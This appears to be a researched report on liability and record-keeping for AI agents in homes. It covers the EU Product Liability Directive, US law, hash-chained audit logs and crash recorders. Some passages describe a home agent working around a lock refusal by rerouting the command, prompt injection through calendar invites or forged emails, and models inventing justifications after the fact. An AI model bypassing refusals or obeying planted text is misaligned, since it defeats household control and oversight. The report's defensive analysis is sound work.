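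The maker cannot use its terms of service to limit its liability to an injured person, because the directive forbids any contract term that does so. A court can reduce the compensation if the claimant was partly at fault, but not on the grounds that an outsider, such as a burglar, contributed to the damage. Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market.

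### Which countries are ready

The directive applies only through national law, which each of the 27 member states has to pass by December 9, 2026. Many will be late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known public progress, including Spain and Greece.

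Germany's parliament scheduled a vote for October 8, according to *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026), and a press release from that week, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), announced that the law had passed. Nicolas (2026) wrote in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* on December 1 that the new rules would cover apps, software and AI from December 9. Austria will miss the deadline. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on December 4 that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament. Until parliament passes one, Austrian claimants will generally have to rely on existing national law.

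### A burst pipe

Suppose a family goes away in January and its agent turns the heating off to save energy. The temperature drops to minus eight, a pipe freezes and bursts, and water ruins the floor and a sofa.

The directive covers this kind of loss. People can claim for "damage to, or destruction of, any property" and for the material losses that follow, which should include the cost of drying out the house. The family could not claim for the defective product itself or for equipment used only for work, though a laptop used for both work and private life is covered. If a company owns the building, it cannot claim for the floor, because only natural persons have a right to compensation, but a tenant could still claim for the sofa.

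The family would also have a good argument that the product was defective. Frozen pipes are a well-known danger, and the public can reasonably expect a product that controls heating to keep a house above freezing. Flooding is a typical result of that failure, so the court could presume that the defect caused it. The maker's best defence would be a record showing that the owner had told the agent to turn the heating off completely, or had overridden a frost warning. Even then, the family could argue that the instruction was foreseeable misuse, and the court might reduce the compensation instead of refusing it.

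### A stolen laptop

The front-door theft is a difficult case because the thief took the laptop and the jewellery without damaging or destroying them. In other respects, the case against the maker seems even stronger. The agent unlocked an empty house two hours early, the burglar's part in the theft does not reduce the maker's liability, and the lodger can sue without having agreed to anything.

The directive does not mention theft. A claimant could argue that stolen property is effectively destroyed if the owner will never get it back, and that the law is meant to protect consumers. The maker could reply that the directive covers only the types of damage it lists, and that losing possession is not one of them. Both readings are possible, but the maker's fits the wording better. Until the courts settle the question, a lodger cannot count on being paid.

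The directive would more clearly cover a vase that the burglar smashed and a medically recognized psychological injury from the break-in. It also covers the destruction of private data, but files on a stolen laptop may still exist, and if the owner has a free backup, there is no material loss to compensate.

For the laptop, the household and the lodger could turn to other national rules on contracts or negligence, which the directive leaves in place, but they would have to do so without the directive's presumptions and disclosure order. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI liability directive, to make claims based on fault easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want such a law back, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, argues that the AI Act already provides a full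 rulebook. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has also called the AI Act sufficient to address the risks of autonomous agents. But the AI Act sets duties for companies and gives the lodger no right to compensation, so it does not replace the withdrawn proposal.

The directive's recitals also exclude "pure economic loss", a financial loss that does not follow from an injury or from damage to property or data. If an agent buys an unwanted plane ticket, the user cannot claim compensation under the directive.

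### Suing in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the directive. Product liability there is mostly state law, and judges have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025, in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a federal trial judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the company behind a chatbot app, to the extent that they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. Other courts are free to disagree with this early ruling. A claim should be easier if the agent is built into a lock or a robot, which is plainly a product, than if the owner connected a cloud service to the house. Many states also bar product liability claims for purely financial losses.

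The State of California's *California AB 316* (2025), now codified in *Civil Code section 1714.46*, took effect on January 1, 2026. It bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". In the plumber case, the maker could not use the defense that the agent chose one o'clock by itself.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The ban creates no new right to compensation, so the lodger would still have to prove negligence or a defect. The defendant can still argue that something else caused the theft or that nobody could have foreseen it. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the state senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify its effect on such defenses. Because the ban also covers defendants who "used" the AI, a resident who had set up the agent could not blame its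 autonomy either if the lodger sued them.

Contracts give makers more protection in the United States than in Europe. A maker can often limit what it owes an account holder for lost property, and it can require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court. In AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion (2011), the Supreme Court let companies use arbitration clauses to keep customers out of class actions, leaving each customer with a claim often too small to pursue alone. Lawyers can respond by filing many individual claims at once. After they filed more than 75,000 arbitration demands against Amazon, largely on behalf of Echo users, Amazon changed its terms in 2021 so that customers could sue in court. An arbitration clause would not normally bind a lodger who never accepted the terms.

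In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would class AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced that June, would instead shield developers from some claims if they publish information about their models, but it concerns AI used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. Neither bill is law, and both will lapse when the new Congress begins in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

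### Orders nobody wanted

American law covers mistaken purchases more fully than the directive does. The main text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that 52 states and territories have enacted, according to Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents*. It defines an electronic agent as a program that acts "without review or action by an individual" and makes contracts formed by such programs binding. An order placed by a household's agent therefore counts as the household's own, provided the seller can show that it came from that household.

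The act lets people undo some mistakes. If a shopper and a retailer have agreed that any order above $200 will trigger an alert, and the retailer fails to send one when the shopper's agent spends $900, the shopper may be able to reverse the transaction. Without such an agreement, the act protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as typing 11 instead of 1 on a website, if that agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must report the error promptly and must not have benefited from the goods. Home agents create a new problem because the shopper's own agent can make the error, and the rule fits that case badly.

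In the plane-ticket example from OpenAI's paper on agents, the user would therefore probably owe the airline the fare. Whether the user could recover it from the agent's maker depends partly on how the agent works. Consumer Reports points out that it may be unclear whether the user, the agent's provider or the seller is responsible for an unintended action if the agent logs in with the user's own password. If the provider instead runs the agent under its own identity and acts on the user's behalf, it may owe the user a duty to act with reasonable care. Some companies are setting their own rules before courts decide. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan Chase announced on October 13, 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear the resulting losses.

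### Objections and replies

Most mistakes by home agents will do little damage, and few people go to court over a cold evening or a €60 grocery order. The directive makes small claims somewhat easier by dropping the 1985 law's €500 minimum for property damage. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that consumer organizations can combine small claims in a representative action. That would work well if one bad update froze the pipes in 500 homes, but less well for errors that differ from one home to the next, as an agent's errors often will. When fewer people claim, makers have less reason to prevent harm. In the burglary example, if only one household in ten claims, the maker's yearly bill falls from €40,000 to €4,000, and an expensive safeguard may no longer be worth adding.

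Suing can also be too expensive, since an expert who can analyze an agent's logs may charge more than the laptop was worth. The presumptions reduce the need for experts, and Jones Day expects outside investors to fund more lawsuits. Home insurance may do more for ordinary families, though it doesn't help a lodger who has none. The directive allows an insurer that has paid for a flooded floor to take over the family's claim and sue the maker. The family gets its money without having to sue, and an insurer that sees forty similar floods can more easily notice that they involved the same agent.

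Critics also doubt that liability can work when a model developer, an agent's maker and a lock company can each blame the others. European law addresses this with joint and several liability, which lets a claimant recover the full sum from any one of the companies liable for the same damage and leaves them to divide it among themselves. This helps claimants, but only if at least one company is liable. If the lock worked as designed, the model was as good as its developer promised, and a volunteer's free connector caused the error, there may be nobody to claim from. Households that assembled their own systems are the most exposed to this, and at present they include many of the homes where an agent can open the front door.

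Business groups object that the rules are too vague to plan around. The European Justice Forum, which represents companies, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker. Makers facing an unclear risk may charge more or remove useful features. Some of these changes would serve the law's purpose, because preventing an agent from unlocking doors is a safeguard. But a disabled resident who relies on voice control to let a carer in would lose that ability, and the loss would not show up in compensation claims.

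Liability also compensates people only after they have been harmed, and money is a poor remedy if a robot drops something heavy on a child. Supporters reply that the prospect of paying leads makers to act long before any accident. Insurers can strengthen this effect, for example by refusing to cover a humanoid until its maker limits the robot's grip. Jones Day reports that insurers are already raising premiums and tightening conditions for manufacturers because of the directive.

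This reply is more convincing for Amazon or Google than for a young robot company. A firm with few assets cannot pay for a serious injury, so the threat of a large award has less effect on it. The directive does not require makers to carry insurance, and member states may, but need not, set up funds for the victims of insolvent companies. Other makers also learn about faults slowly through lawsuits. Member states must publish final judgments from their appeal courts, but a maker that settles privately can keep the fault secret unless another law requires it to report the accident.

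## The case for agents that keep verifiable records

A court can order a maker to disclose its logs, but the order achieves little if the maker never logged the decisive step or if somebody has since altered the entry. For this reason, supporters of the second view of how to govern home agents argue that whoever builds an agent must also build record-keeping into it, because no person or company can answer for an action that nobody can reconstruct.

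In the plumber case, the lock's log alone can't show which fault opened the door. Without the agent's records, a maker that paid for the loss would still not know what to fix, and the door could open early again the next week. Good records also clear people who did nothing wrong. If the residents suspect the cleaner of leaving the door open, an entry showing that the agent unlocked it will settle the dispute.

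If a log is missing information, investigators can't add it afterwards. Nian and colleagues prove a simple version of this point for rules that a computer can check. Take the rule that an agent may unlock the door only after a resident approves. If the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from it whether the agent followed the rule, even if it lists every unlocking for ten years, so the verdict is "undecidable".

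Nian and colleagues argue that records are needed even when software can stop bad actions, because people will still want to know why it let another action through. The same software can also write the record. They argue that records will still be needed as models improve and make fewer mistakes, because many failures come from the parts around the model, such as a changed outside service or an updated tool. This second argument is convincing for homes, where several companies can each change part of the system.

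### From a ledger of actions to an audit screen

OpenAI researchers proposed much of this in 2023. Shavit and colleagues listed seven practices for companies and users:

1. Test whether the agent suits the task.
2. Limit what it can do, and require approval for important actions.
3. Give it cautious default behavior, such as not spending the user's money.
4. Make its activity legible, meaning that the user can see what it did and why.
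5. Have a second AI system monitor it.
6. Make its actions attributable to somebody.
7. Make sure that people can interrupt it.

They consider it particularly important for legibility that the user gets a ledger of the agent's actions. A ledger slows the agent down less than asking for approval at every step, so it can cover many more actions. But they add that actions people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. Turning the heating on an hour early meets this condition, but unlocking an empty house does not, because locking the door again won't bring back anything stolen in the meantime. By this test, a ledger is enough for most of what a home agent does, but not for unlocking the front door.

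The agent has to write the ledger as it acts, because Shavit and colleagues warn that a model asked later to justify an action is likely to make up a reason. The reasoning it writes while working may not reflect the real causes of its actions either, and it can run to thousands of words per action. Few families would read that much, so Shavit and colleagues suggest that a second AI system could check it. This may double the running cost if the second system uses the same model. A malicious message that takes over the agent could also take over the second system when it reads the message.

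Attributability is meant to make people answer for what their agents do. Each running agent could have a unique identifier, like a company's registration number, that can be traced to the person it acts for. Shavit and colleagues would keep identification optional in many situations, to avoid surveillance. But an outside service could require it when money or private data is at stake. A lock manufacturer could also design its locks to reject any unlock command without a valid identifier and to save the identifier with each command they accept. The household would then have a second record, outside the agent's control, of which agent opened the door. Criminals would have good reason to forge identifiers, and Shavit and colleagues do not settle how to prevent that.

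For an agent to be interruptible, users should be able to stop one kind of action, for instance by withdrawing the agent's access to a bank card, shut the agent down completely, and stop any other agents it has started. An interruption halfway through a task can cause harm, so Shavit and colleagues suggest that agents prepare a fallback in advance. Their example is an agent that is turned off after sending two of five meeting invitations, but has already set up a message to notify the two guests. In a home, an agent should have the locking command ready before it opens the door, in case a resident shuts it down while the door is open. Without a record of the shutdown and the fallback, a door left open because of the resident's interruption would look like the agent's mistake.

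*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) focuses on visibility for regulators, investigators and other businesses rather than for the user. It examines three measures: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

An agent could attach an identifier to each request it sends to a service, much as a web browser sends a website a short description of itself. The identifier could come with an "agent card" listing the model, the model's test results and past incidents, the agent's own tools and permissions, and the people and companies behind it. A lock company could use the card to reject agents that had not passed a security test.

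Real-time monitoring checks an agent's actions as they happen, without anyone having to store them. It suits clear rules, such as a spending limit, because software has to decide at once whether to raise an alarm. It can also combine signals from many agents. If a bad update made one company's agents unlock 3,000 front doors in the same minute, each household would see one odd event, but the company could see the pattern and stop the rest. Monitoring helps less when an action looks harmless at the time, such as unlocking one door for a plumber during the day.

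Activity logs cover those cases. Chan and colleagues point out that the company running the agent and the company providing a tool can each keep a log. The agent's log shows how a tool affected its behavior, and the tool provider's log shows what agents did with the tool. Chan and colleagues would scale the amount of detail to the risk, partly because detailed logs expose users' private lives. They present all three measures as options that need more research and don't call for companies to adopt them immediately.

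Chan and colleagues' proposals work best when a company runs the agent on its own servers and sees everything that goes in and out. They treat agents that people run on their own hardware as a separate problem. One of their remedies is to involve the companies that rent out computing power, but this is aimed at very large deployments and would not cover a small computer in someone's home.

In May 2026, researchers, AI companies and government safety institutes met in Singapore, and auditability became one of ten principles in international guidance on managing the risks of agents. Authorized people should be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, while it runs and afterwards. Developers should log inputs, tool calls and their settings, outcomes and reasoning, and build audit interfaces where end users can inspect what the agent did for them. Whoever deploys the agent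 should protect the logs against tampering. When several agents work together, the operator of the system that coordinates them should keep their records consistent. In a family that connects Claude to Home Assistant, the closest thing to such an operator is the resident who set it up.

### What a home action record should contain

Nian and colleagues break an audit down into five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it followed the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. A log can record an action without enough detail to answer them. If an entry reads "lock command sent" but leaves out which door and whether the command was to lock or unlock, nobody can reconstruct the action.

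The table gives a fuller record of an invented version of the plumber case. The resident says "three", the plumber's firm emails at 11:40 to offer one o'clock, and the agent moves the unlocking earlier without asking anyone.

| Field | Entry in the example | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | Entry 212, 13:00:02, with time zone | The order of events |
| Agent | The household's agent, under its own account | Whether an agent or a resident acted |
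| Software versions | Agent, model and lock connector, each with a version number | Whether an update changed the behavior |
| Authority | Resident A, who gave the agent access to the lock in March | On whose behalf the agent acted |
| Instruction | "Let the plumber in at three", spoken at 08:10 | Whether the agent misheard |
| Other inputs | Email at 11:40: "We can come at one" | Why the time changed |
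| Decision | Unlocking moved from 15:00 to 13:00 at 11:42 | When the mistake arose |
| Rule checked | "Ask before unlocking an empty house": not switched on | Whether a safeguard existed |
| Command | Unlock front door | What the agent did |
| Result | Lock confirmed at 13:00:04, no earlier attempts | Whether the door really opened |
| Chance to stop it | Alert sent to Resident A at 12:55, not opened | Who could have intervened |

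With these entries, the inquiry can answer every question except who pays. They show that the agent heard correctly and the lock worked, so that dispute is now about whether the maker should have required a confirmation and whether Resident A should have switched one on.

A log's field for earlier attempts is easy to leave out. Nian and colleagues describe an office agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second try. A log showing only the sent email would make this look like an ordinary success. Similarly, suppose Google's system refuses a home agent's command to open a lock, and the agent then sends the command to the same lock through Home Assistant. An investigator who saw only the second command would miss that the agent had worked around a refusal.

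### Recording where an instruction came from

In the example, the resident said "three", but the agent acted on an email. A record with a single "instruction" field could contain either text, and the email might be mistaken for the resident's own words. A language model receives a resident's request, a web page and an email all as text, and it can follow instructions in text it was only supposed to read. In 2025, researchers showed that text planted in a calendar invitation could make a home assistant operate connected devices.

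The email in the plumber case might therefore have come from the plumber's firm or from a burglar who knew that a plumber was due. To tell these apart, the record needs the exact text, how it reached the agent, the account or address it came from, and whether the household had allowed that sender to change a resident's instruction. Because an address can be forged, the record should also include the original message, with the technical details of its route. Shavit and colleagues similarly suggest showing users the inputs that an agent receives from tools and other agents, so that users can notice an outsider trying to manipulate the agent.

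The source of the change also affects who is responsible. If a resident moved the appointment, the household will have a weak claim against the maker. If a genuine email from the firm prompted the change, the question is why the agent let a tradesman's message control a lock. If a burglar wrote the email, the maker may also face a security claim.

Long chains of delegation make this harder. A resident may give a job to one agent, which passes it to another, which uses a stranger's connector to reach the lock. The lock can then identify only the connector. According to Nian and colleagues, tracing an outcome back through several agents is still largely unsolved.

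### How a hash chain exposes a change

Even a complete record is weak evidence if its owner can edit it. After a burglary, someone who forgot to switch on a safeguard might edit the log to show that it was on. A hash chain makes such a change detectable.

A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 always produces 64 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. SHA-256 is designed so that nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same hash, or work backwards from a hash to the text.

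To build a chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry's content together with the hash of the entry before it. In symbols, hashₙ = H(hashₙ₋₁, entryₙ), where H is the hash function. The software stores the result with the entry. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value. Here is a chain of four entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

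| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 08:10, resident asks agent to admit plumber at 15:00 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 11:42, agent moves unlocking to 13:00 after email | 7c1e | b93a |
| 3 | 13:00, agent sends unlock command | b93a | 20d5 |
| 4 | 13:00, lock confirms | 20d5 | e86f |

Suppose someone at the maker changes entry 2 to "resident moves unlocking to 13:00" to blame the household. An investigator checks the log by recalculating every hash. The new text of entry 2 gives 51c8, but the stored hash is b93a, so the check fails at that entry.

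The forger could replace the stored hash with 51c8. Entry 3 would then fail, because it still contains b93a as the previous hash. Correcting that value changes entry 3's contents and therefore its own hash, perhaps to 9f02, so entry 4 fails too. After correcting entry 4, the forger has a chain with no internal errors, but its last hash is now 3d77 instead of e86f.

The forgery therefore succeeds unless somebody else has kept the old final hash, so a chain needs an outside checkpoint, a copy of the latest hash sent regularly to someone who cannot easily be persuaded to change it. That could be an insurer, the lock manufacturer, a public service for storing hashes, or even the lodger, whose phone might receive a new hash every hour. The lodger could not read the family's log from the hash, but if the log came out in a later dispute, the lodger could show whether somebody had rewritten it.

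Nian and colleagues grade the protection of records on four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change entries unnoticed. At level 1, the system only lets people add entries. At level 2, a hash chain links the entries, and at level 3 they also carry a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check with a matching public key. Home Assistant's standard database would be at level 0 because the owner can edit it.

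### What a chain leaves unproved

A hash chain can't detect an entry that was false when the agent wrote it. If the agent logs that a resident approved unlocking the door when nobody did, every hash will still be correct. The best protection is a second record from a different source, such as the lock's own log or the approvals stored on the resident's phone.

The chain also can't show that it is complete. If the agent unlocks the door without writing an entry, the entries before and after follow one another and nothing looks wrong. To prevent this, the lock could refuse commands that don't come through the logging software. An investigator could also compare the agent's log with the lock's to find unlockings that appear in only one.

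The last entries in a chain are the easiest to delete without detection. Somebody who deletes entries 3 and 4 leaves entries 1 and 2 intact, as though the log had stopped at 11:42. A checkpoint from noon would still match, because the last hash at noon was b93a. Only a checkpoint from after 13:00 would reveal that two entries were missing. With hourly checkpoints, a resident who found the house burgled would have at most an hour after the unlocking to remove the evidence. For locks and payments, it would make sense to send a checkpoint after every action.

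### Tests of the parts

Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of results. The first concerns current software. They used a scanner called Agent Audit to examine the code of six well-known open-source agent projects without running it. The scanner reported 617 security problems and classed 269 as critical. In 64% of cases, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it.

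The paper uses security flaws as indirect evidence, on the reasoning that a log is unreliable if an attacker can feed false data into the tools it describes. The figure is therefore not a count of missing records. Only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier, and none of the six projects is a home product. The scan gives a reason to distrust agent logs in general but doesn't measure how good the logs of Alexa+ or Gemini for Home are.

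The second set of results is stronger because it measures how much keeping good records slows an agent down. A program called Aegis sits between the model and its tools. Before a tool runs, Aegis examines the request and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. It then writes a signed, hash-chained record with the tool's name, the full request, the output, the time and the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive requests, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of requests. A model usually takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so a person waiting for a door to open would not notice the added delay.

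Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in the test, but its developers had chosen them. It wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless requests. If that rate held for a home agent making 100 requests a day, the household would face about one needless interruption daily. Aegis can identify which program made a request but can only partly identify who delegated the job to that program, so it would not fully solve the problem of the stranger's connector.

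The third set covers cases where the logs are gone. The method, implicit execution tracing, slightly shifts each agent's choice of words. The shifts are too small for a reader to notice, but an investigator with the right key can use them to work out which agent wrote which passage. In tests with groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the text's units to the correct agent. With all the agents' identity labels removed, a stricter measure of attribution fell to 21% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods.

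This method might help a household find out which of several agents wrote a misleading message to the plumber. It would help little with the lock, because an unlock command contains hardly any text in which to hide a signal. It also can't restore an altered record or show whether an agent followed a rule. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that recovery is no substitute for good logging.

The authors built all three tools, and they acknowledge that independent tests would strengthen their case. They also haven't audited a single working product all the way from the first instruction to a verdict on responsibility. But they have shown that fast, signed logging is technically possible, so a maker can hardly refuse it by saying it would make the agent too slow.

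They also propose an "Auditability Card" that makers could adopt now. It would list which actions a product records, which stages of a task the record covers, which rules people can check from it, how far it traces responsibility, what protects it from changes, and what happens if the record is missing. Buyers comparing two home agents can't easily find this information today.

### A log on the household's own computer

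Aegis is a general tool for developers, while *Right to History*, by the independent researcher Zhang (2026), focuses on people at home. Zhang argues that because people already have rights to the data that companies hold about them, they should also have a right to a complete and verifiable record of everything an AI agent does on their own hardware.

Zhang's program, PunkGo, puts this into practice. Agents submit each action to a small central program, which checks whether the agent has permission, records the action and returns a receipt. Agents can't write to the log directly. The owner can mark certain kinds of action as needing approval. PunkGo then logs each request for such an action, waits for a person to answer, and logs the answer. A rejected request still uses a fifth of the budget the agent would have spent on the approved action, to discourage agents from repeating requests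 until someone approves.

PunkGo arranges its hashes in a Merkle tree instead of a simple chain. The program combines the entries' hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash remains, called the root. The root changes if any entry changes, as the last hash of a chain does. The advantage is that the owner can prove that one entry belongs to the log without showing the others. For a log of 10,000 entries, the proof needs only 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. A family could give its insurer the entry for the unlocking at 13:00 and the proof, without revealing the rest of the week's entries.

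To test the protection, Zhang submitted five actions and then bypassed PunkGo to change the third in the stored data. The altered entry no longer matched its hash, and the proof failed as intended. In another test, all 15 permitted actions appeared in the log. The median time to record an action was about 1.3 milliseconds or less, and PunkGo could handle roughly 400 actions a second on a powerful desktop computer.

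That is fast enough for a home, but the log does not yet scale well. Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 entries because filling the log took too long. An agent that takes 300 actions a day would reach that number in about 11 months. Zhang attributes the slowness to a fixable flaw in how the program loads old hashes.

PunkGo's design has other limits. It records what an agent reports having done without checking that it happened. It also leaves out attempts that it rejects. In the test, five forbidden actions left no entries, which keeps the log tidy but would hide an agent's failed attempts to open a door. Zhang says recording rejections would be a simple option to add.

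PunkGo's most serious limit in a home is that someone with full control of the computer can stop it, change the data and calculate a new tree. Zhang excludes this case from the guarantees and says that exposing the tampering would require sending the root to an outside party. PunkGo can export signed roots, but it has no service to receive them. The exclusion is reasonable if the aim is to protect one person from an untrustworthy agent. In the plumber case, though, the person with full control is probably the resident who set up the agent, and the lodger may want compensation from that resident.

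When an agent runs in the cloud, the maker rather than the resident holds the log and may be the defendant. Outside checkpoints work in both situations. The maker could send the latest hash to the household every hour, just as the resident could send it to the lodger.

### Why the EU's logging duty seldom reaches the home

Article 12 of the EU AI Act already requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The recorded events must be useful for identifying risks, monitoring the product after it goes on sale and overseeing its operation. The article specifies what to log only for certain biometric systems, and it does not mention protection against tampering.

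A system can count as high-risk in two ways. It may serve one of the sensitive purposes listed in an annex to the act, such as recruitment, education or biometric identification. Turning on lights and ordering groceries are not on the list. Or it may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under certain EU safety laws, if those laws require an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale.

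The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the act in July 2026 and narrowed the second route. An AI system that serves only convenience, automation or user assistance does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An outside assessment required only because of radio interference no longer makes a product high-risk, which matters for homes because nearly every connected device contains a radio.

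Even before the amendment, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) listed smart home appliances as products that will often fail at least one of the conditions. In *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High Risk AI Systems*, the law firm William Fry reads the guidelines as excluding most such appliances if their purpose is convenience, comfort or efficiency.

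Some equipment in the home could still qualify. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, gives the example of AI that adjusts the flame in a household gas appliance, where a failure could produce carbon monoxide. An agent that controls the heating of a frail person living alone might also endanger health if it failed. But its maker would have to keep logs only if the heating product also needed an outside assessment. Likewise, the duty does not apply to an agent that controls a front-door lock, however badly it performs, if the manufacturer was free to assess the lock without an outside body.

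The duty will also take effect later than planned. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the list of sensitive purposes and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A thermostat's design might stay the same for years, but the exemption should matter less for agents because makers update them so often, provided regulators treat a new AI model or a new ability as a change of design. The amendment leaves most AI requirements for robots to the Machinery Regulation.

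Most people who run their own agents are outside the duty. The act also places duties on "deployers", who use an AI system under their own authority, but its definition excludes personal, non-professional use. Zhang presents PunkGo partly as a way for individuals to comply with Article 12 by themselves. Most of them will have nothing to comply with, so a person's right to a record is the better argument.

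Even a system covered by the duty may not keep the record that a household needs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and whether anyone was really supervising. In the table above, examples would be the authority behind the command, the missing confirmation rule and the alert that nobody opened.

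The narrow scope of Article 12 also weakens the Product Liability Directive's presumption against products that cannot keep legally required logs, because the AI Act will rarely require logs from a home agent. A maker that records too little may therefore face no penalty for it until a judge asks to see the evidence.

### American standards and the sectors they start from

The main effort in the United States so far is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency whose technical standards many companies follow by choice, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026. NIST has asked for comments on how to secure agents, and its cybersecurity center is studying how to identify an agent and check what it is allowed to do. Both subjects matter for a lock that must accept or reject commands.

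NIST chose health care, finance and education for its sector discussions. Home agents could benefit from the results, since a bank and a lock manufacturer need much the same thing from an agent's identifier. But a hospital or a bank can appoint a log administrator who has no personal stake in most disputes. In a home, the administrator is usually one of the residents, so a standard for home agents would also have to specify who outside the household receives the checkpoints.

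## The case for crash recorders and accident reporting

Good records may show one family why its agent opened the front door early, but another family with the same agent learns this only if someone shares the finding. The third view of how to govern home agents comes from the car and aviation industries. Its supporters argue that an industry learns from an accident only if a short record of it survives, the company has to report it, and someone independent investigates.

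*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes an invented case in which an elderly woman lives with a robot that is meant to fetch drinks, remind her to take her medicine and call for help if she falls. A neighbor finds her collapsed on the floor while the robot wanders around, having called nobody. Her family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out why, and the manufacturer might not have the tools to investigate.

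An investigator would ask what happened, why, and what has to change to prevent it happening again. A lawsuit can end in a payment before anyone answers the last question. Aviation therefore keeps safety investigations separate from questions of blame and restricts the use of their evidence in legal claims so that people speak openly. For home agents, this conflicts with the first view, because the lodger in the plumber case needs the same evidence in court.

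### What a car saves from a crash

Nearly every new American car has an event data recorder. *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, puts the share at 99.5% of light vehicles from model year 2021. The recorder continually saves new data over the oldest entries in a small temporary memory. In a crash, it copies this data to permanent memory, using stored electricity in case the battery is cut off.

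The recorder starts copying data when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when an airbag goes off, according to the text of the regulation on CustomsMobile. That speed change requires an average acceleration of about one and a half times gravity, which is more than hard braking produces, so ordinary driving doesn't trigger the recorder.

Every crash recorder must save 15 items, including the car's speed, accelerator position and brake use before the crash, whether the driver wore a seat belt, how sharply the speed changed, and when the front airbags fired. The record does not include sound or video. Manufacturers must also make sure investigators can buy a tool to read the data, whereas the owner of a Nest x Yale Lock apparently cannot export its history.

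Until now the recorder has had to cover only the last five seconds before a crash, at two samples a second. Researchers at Virginia Tech found that five seconds was often too short. Recorders missed the start of the driver's evasive steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of crashes at intersections and 88% of crashes in which a car left the road. The researchers estimated that 20 seconds would capture what drivers did in 90% of cases. In December 2024 NHTSA therefore required 20 seconds at ten samples a second, which raises the number of samples for each item recorded from about 10 to about 200.

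NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) extends manufacturers' original deadline of September 2027. A quarter of the vehicles that each company equips with recorders must now comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031, with later dates for small manufacturers. The upgrade costs between $0.87 and $2.20 per vehicle. The regulation doesn't require anyone to install a recorder, and NHTSA granted the delay partly because some manufacturers might otherwise have switched theirs off. If a rule for home agents applied only to products with recorders, manufacturers could likewise avoid it by leaving recorders out or disabling them. NHTSA also could not estimate how many lives the extra data would save, so the argument for collecting it is that it helps investigators reconstruct crashes.

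The Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data the property of the car's owner or, if the car is leased, the lessee. Others can access it only under certain exceptions, such as with the owner's consent, under a court order, or for safety research that doesn't identify the owner. If lawmakers copied this rule for homes, the resident who owns the agent would control the recording. The lodger, like an injured passenger, would have to ask the owner for it or go to court.

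Self-driving cars raise the further question of whether a person or the software was in control. A group within IEEE, an international engineering association, asked NHTSA to adopt a standard for a separate device that stores the time of each handover. NHTSA declined because the request went beyond the rule it was writing. The same device would suit 1X's NEO, whose owners have no record of when a remote operator takes over from the software.

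### Compulsory crash reports

Since 2021 NHTSA has also required companies to report crashes that involve automation. Its Standing General Order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and "Level 2" assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) counts 106 companies under the order. They must report certain crashes on public roads if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand.

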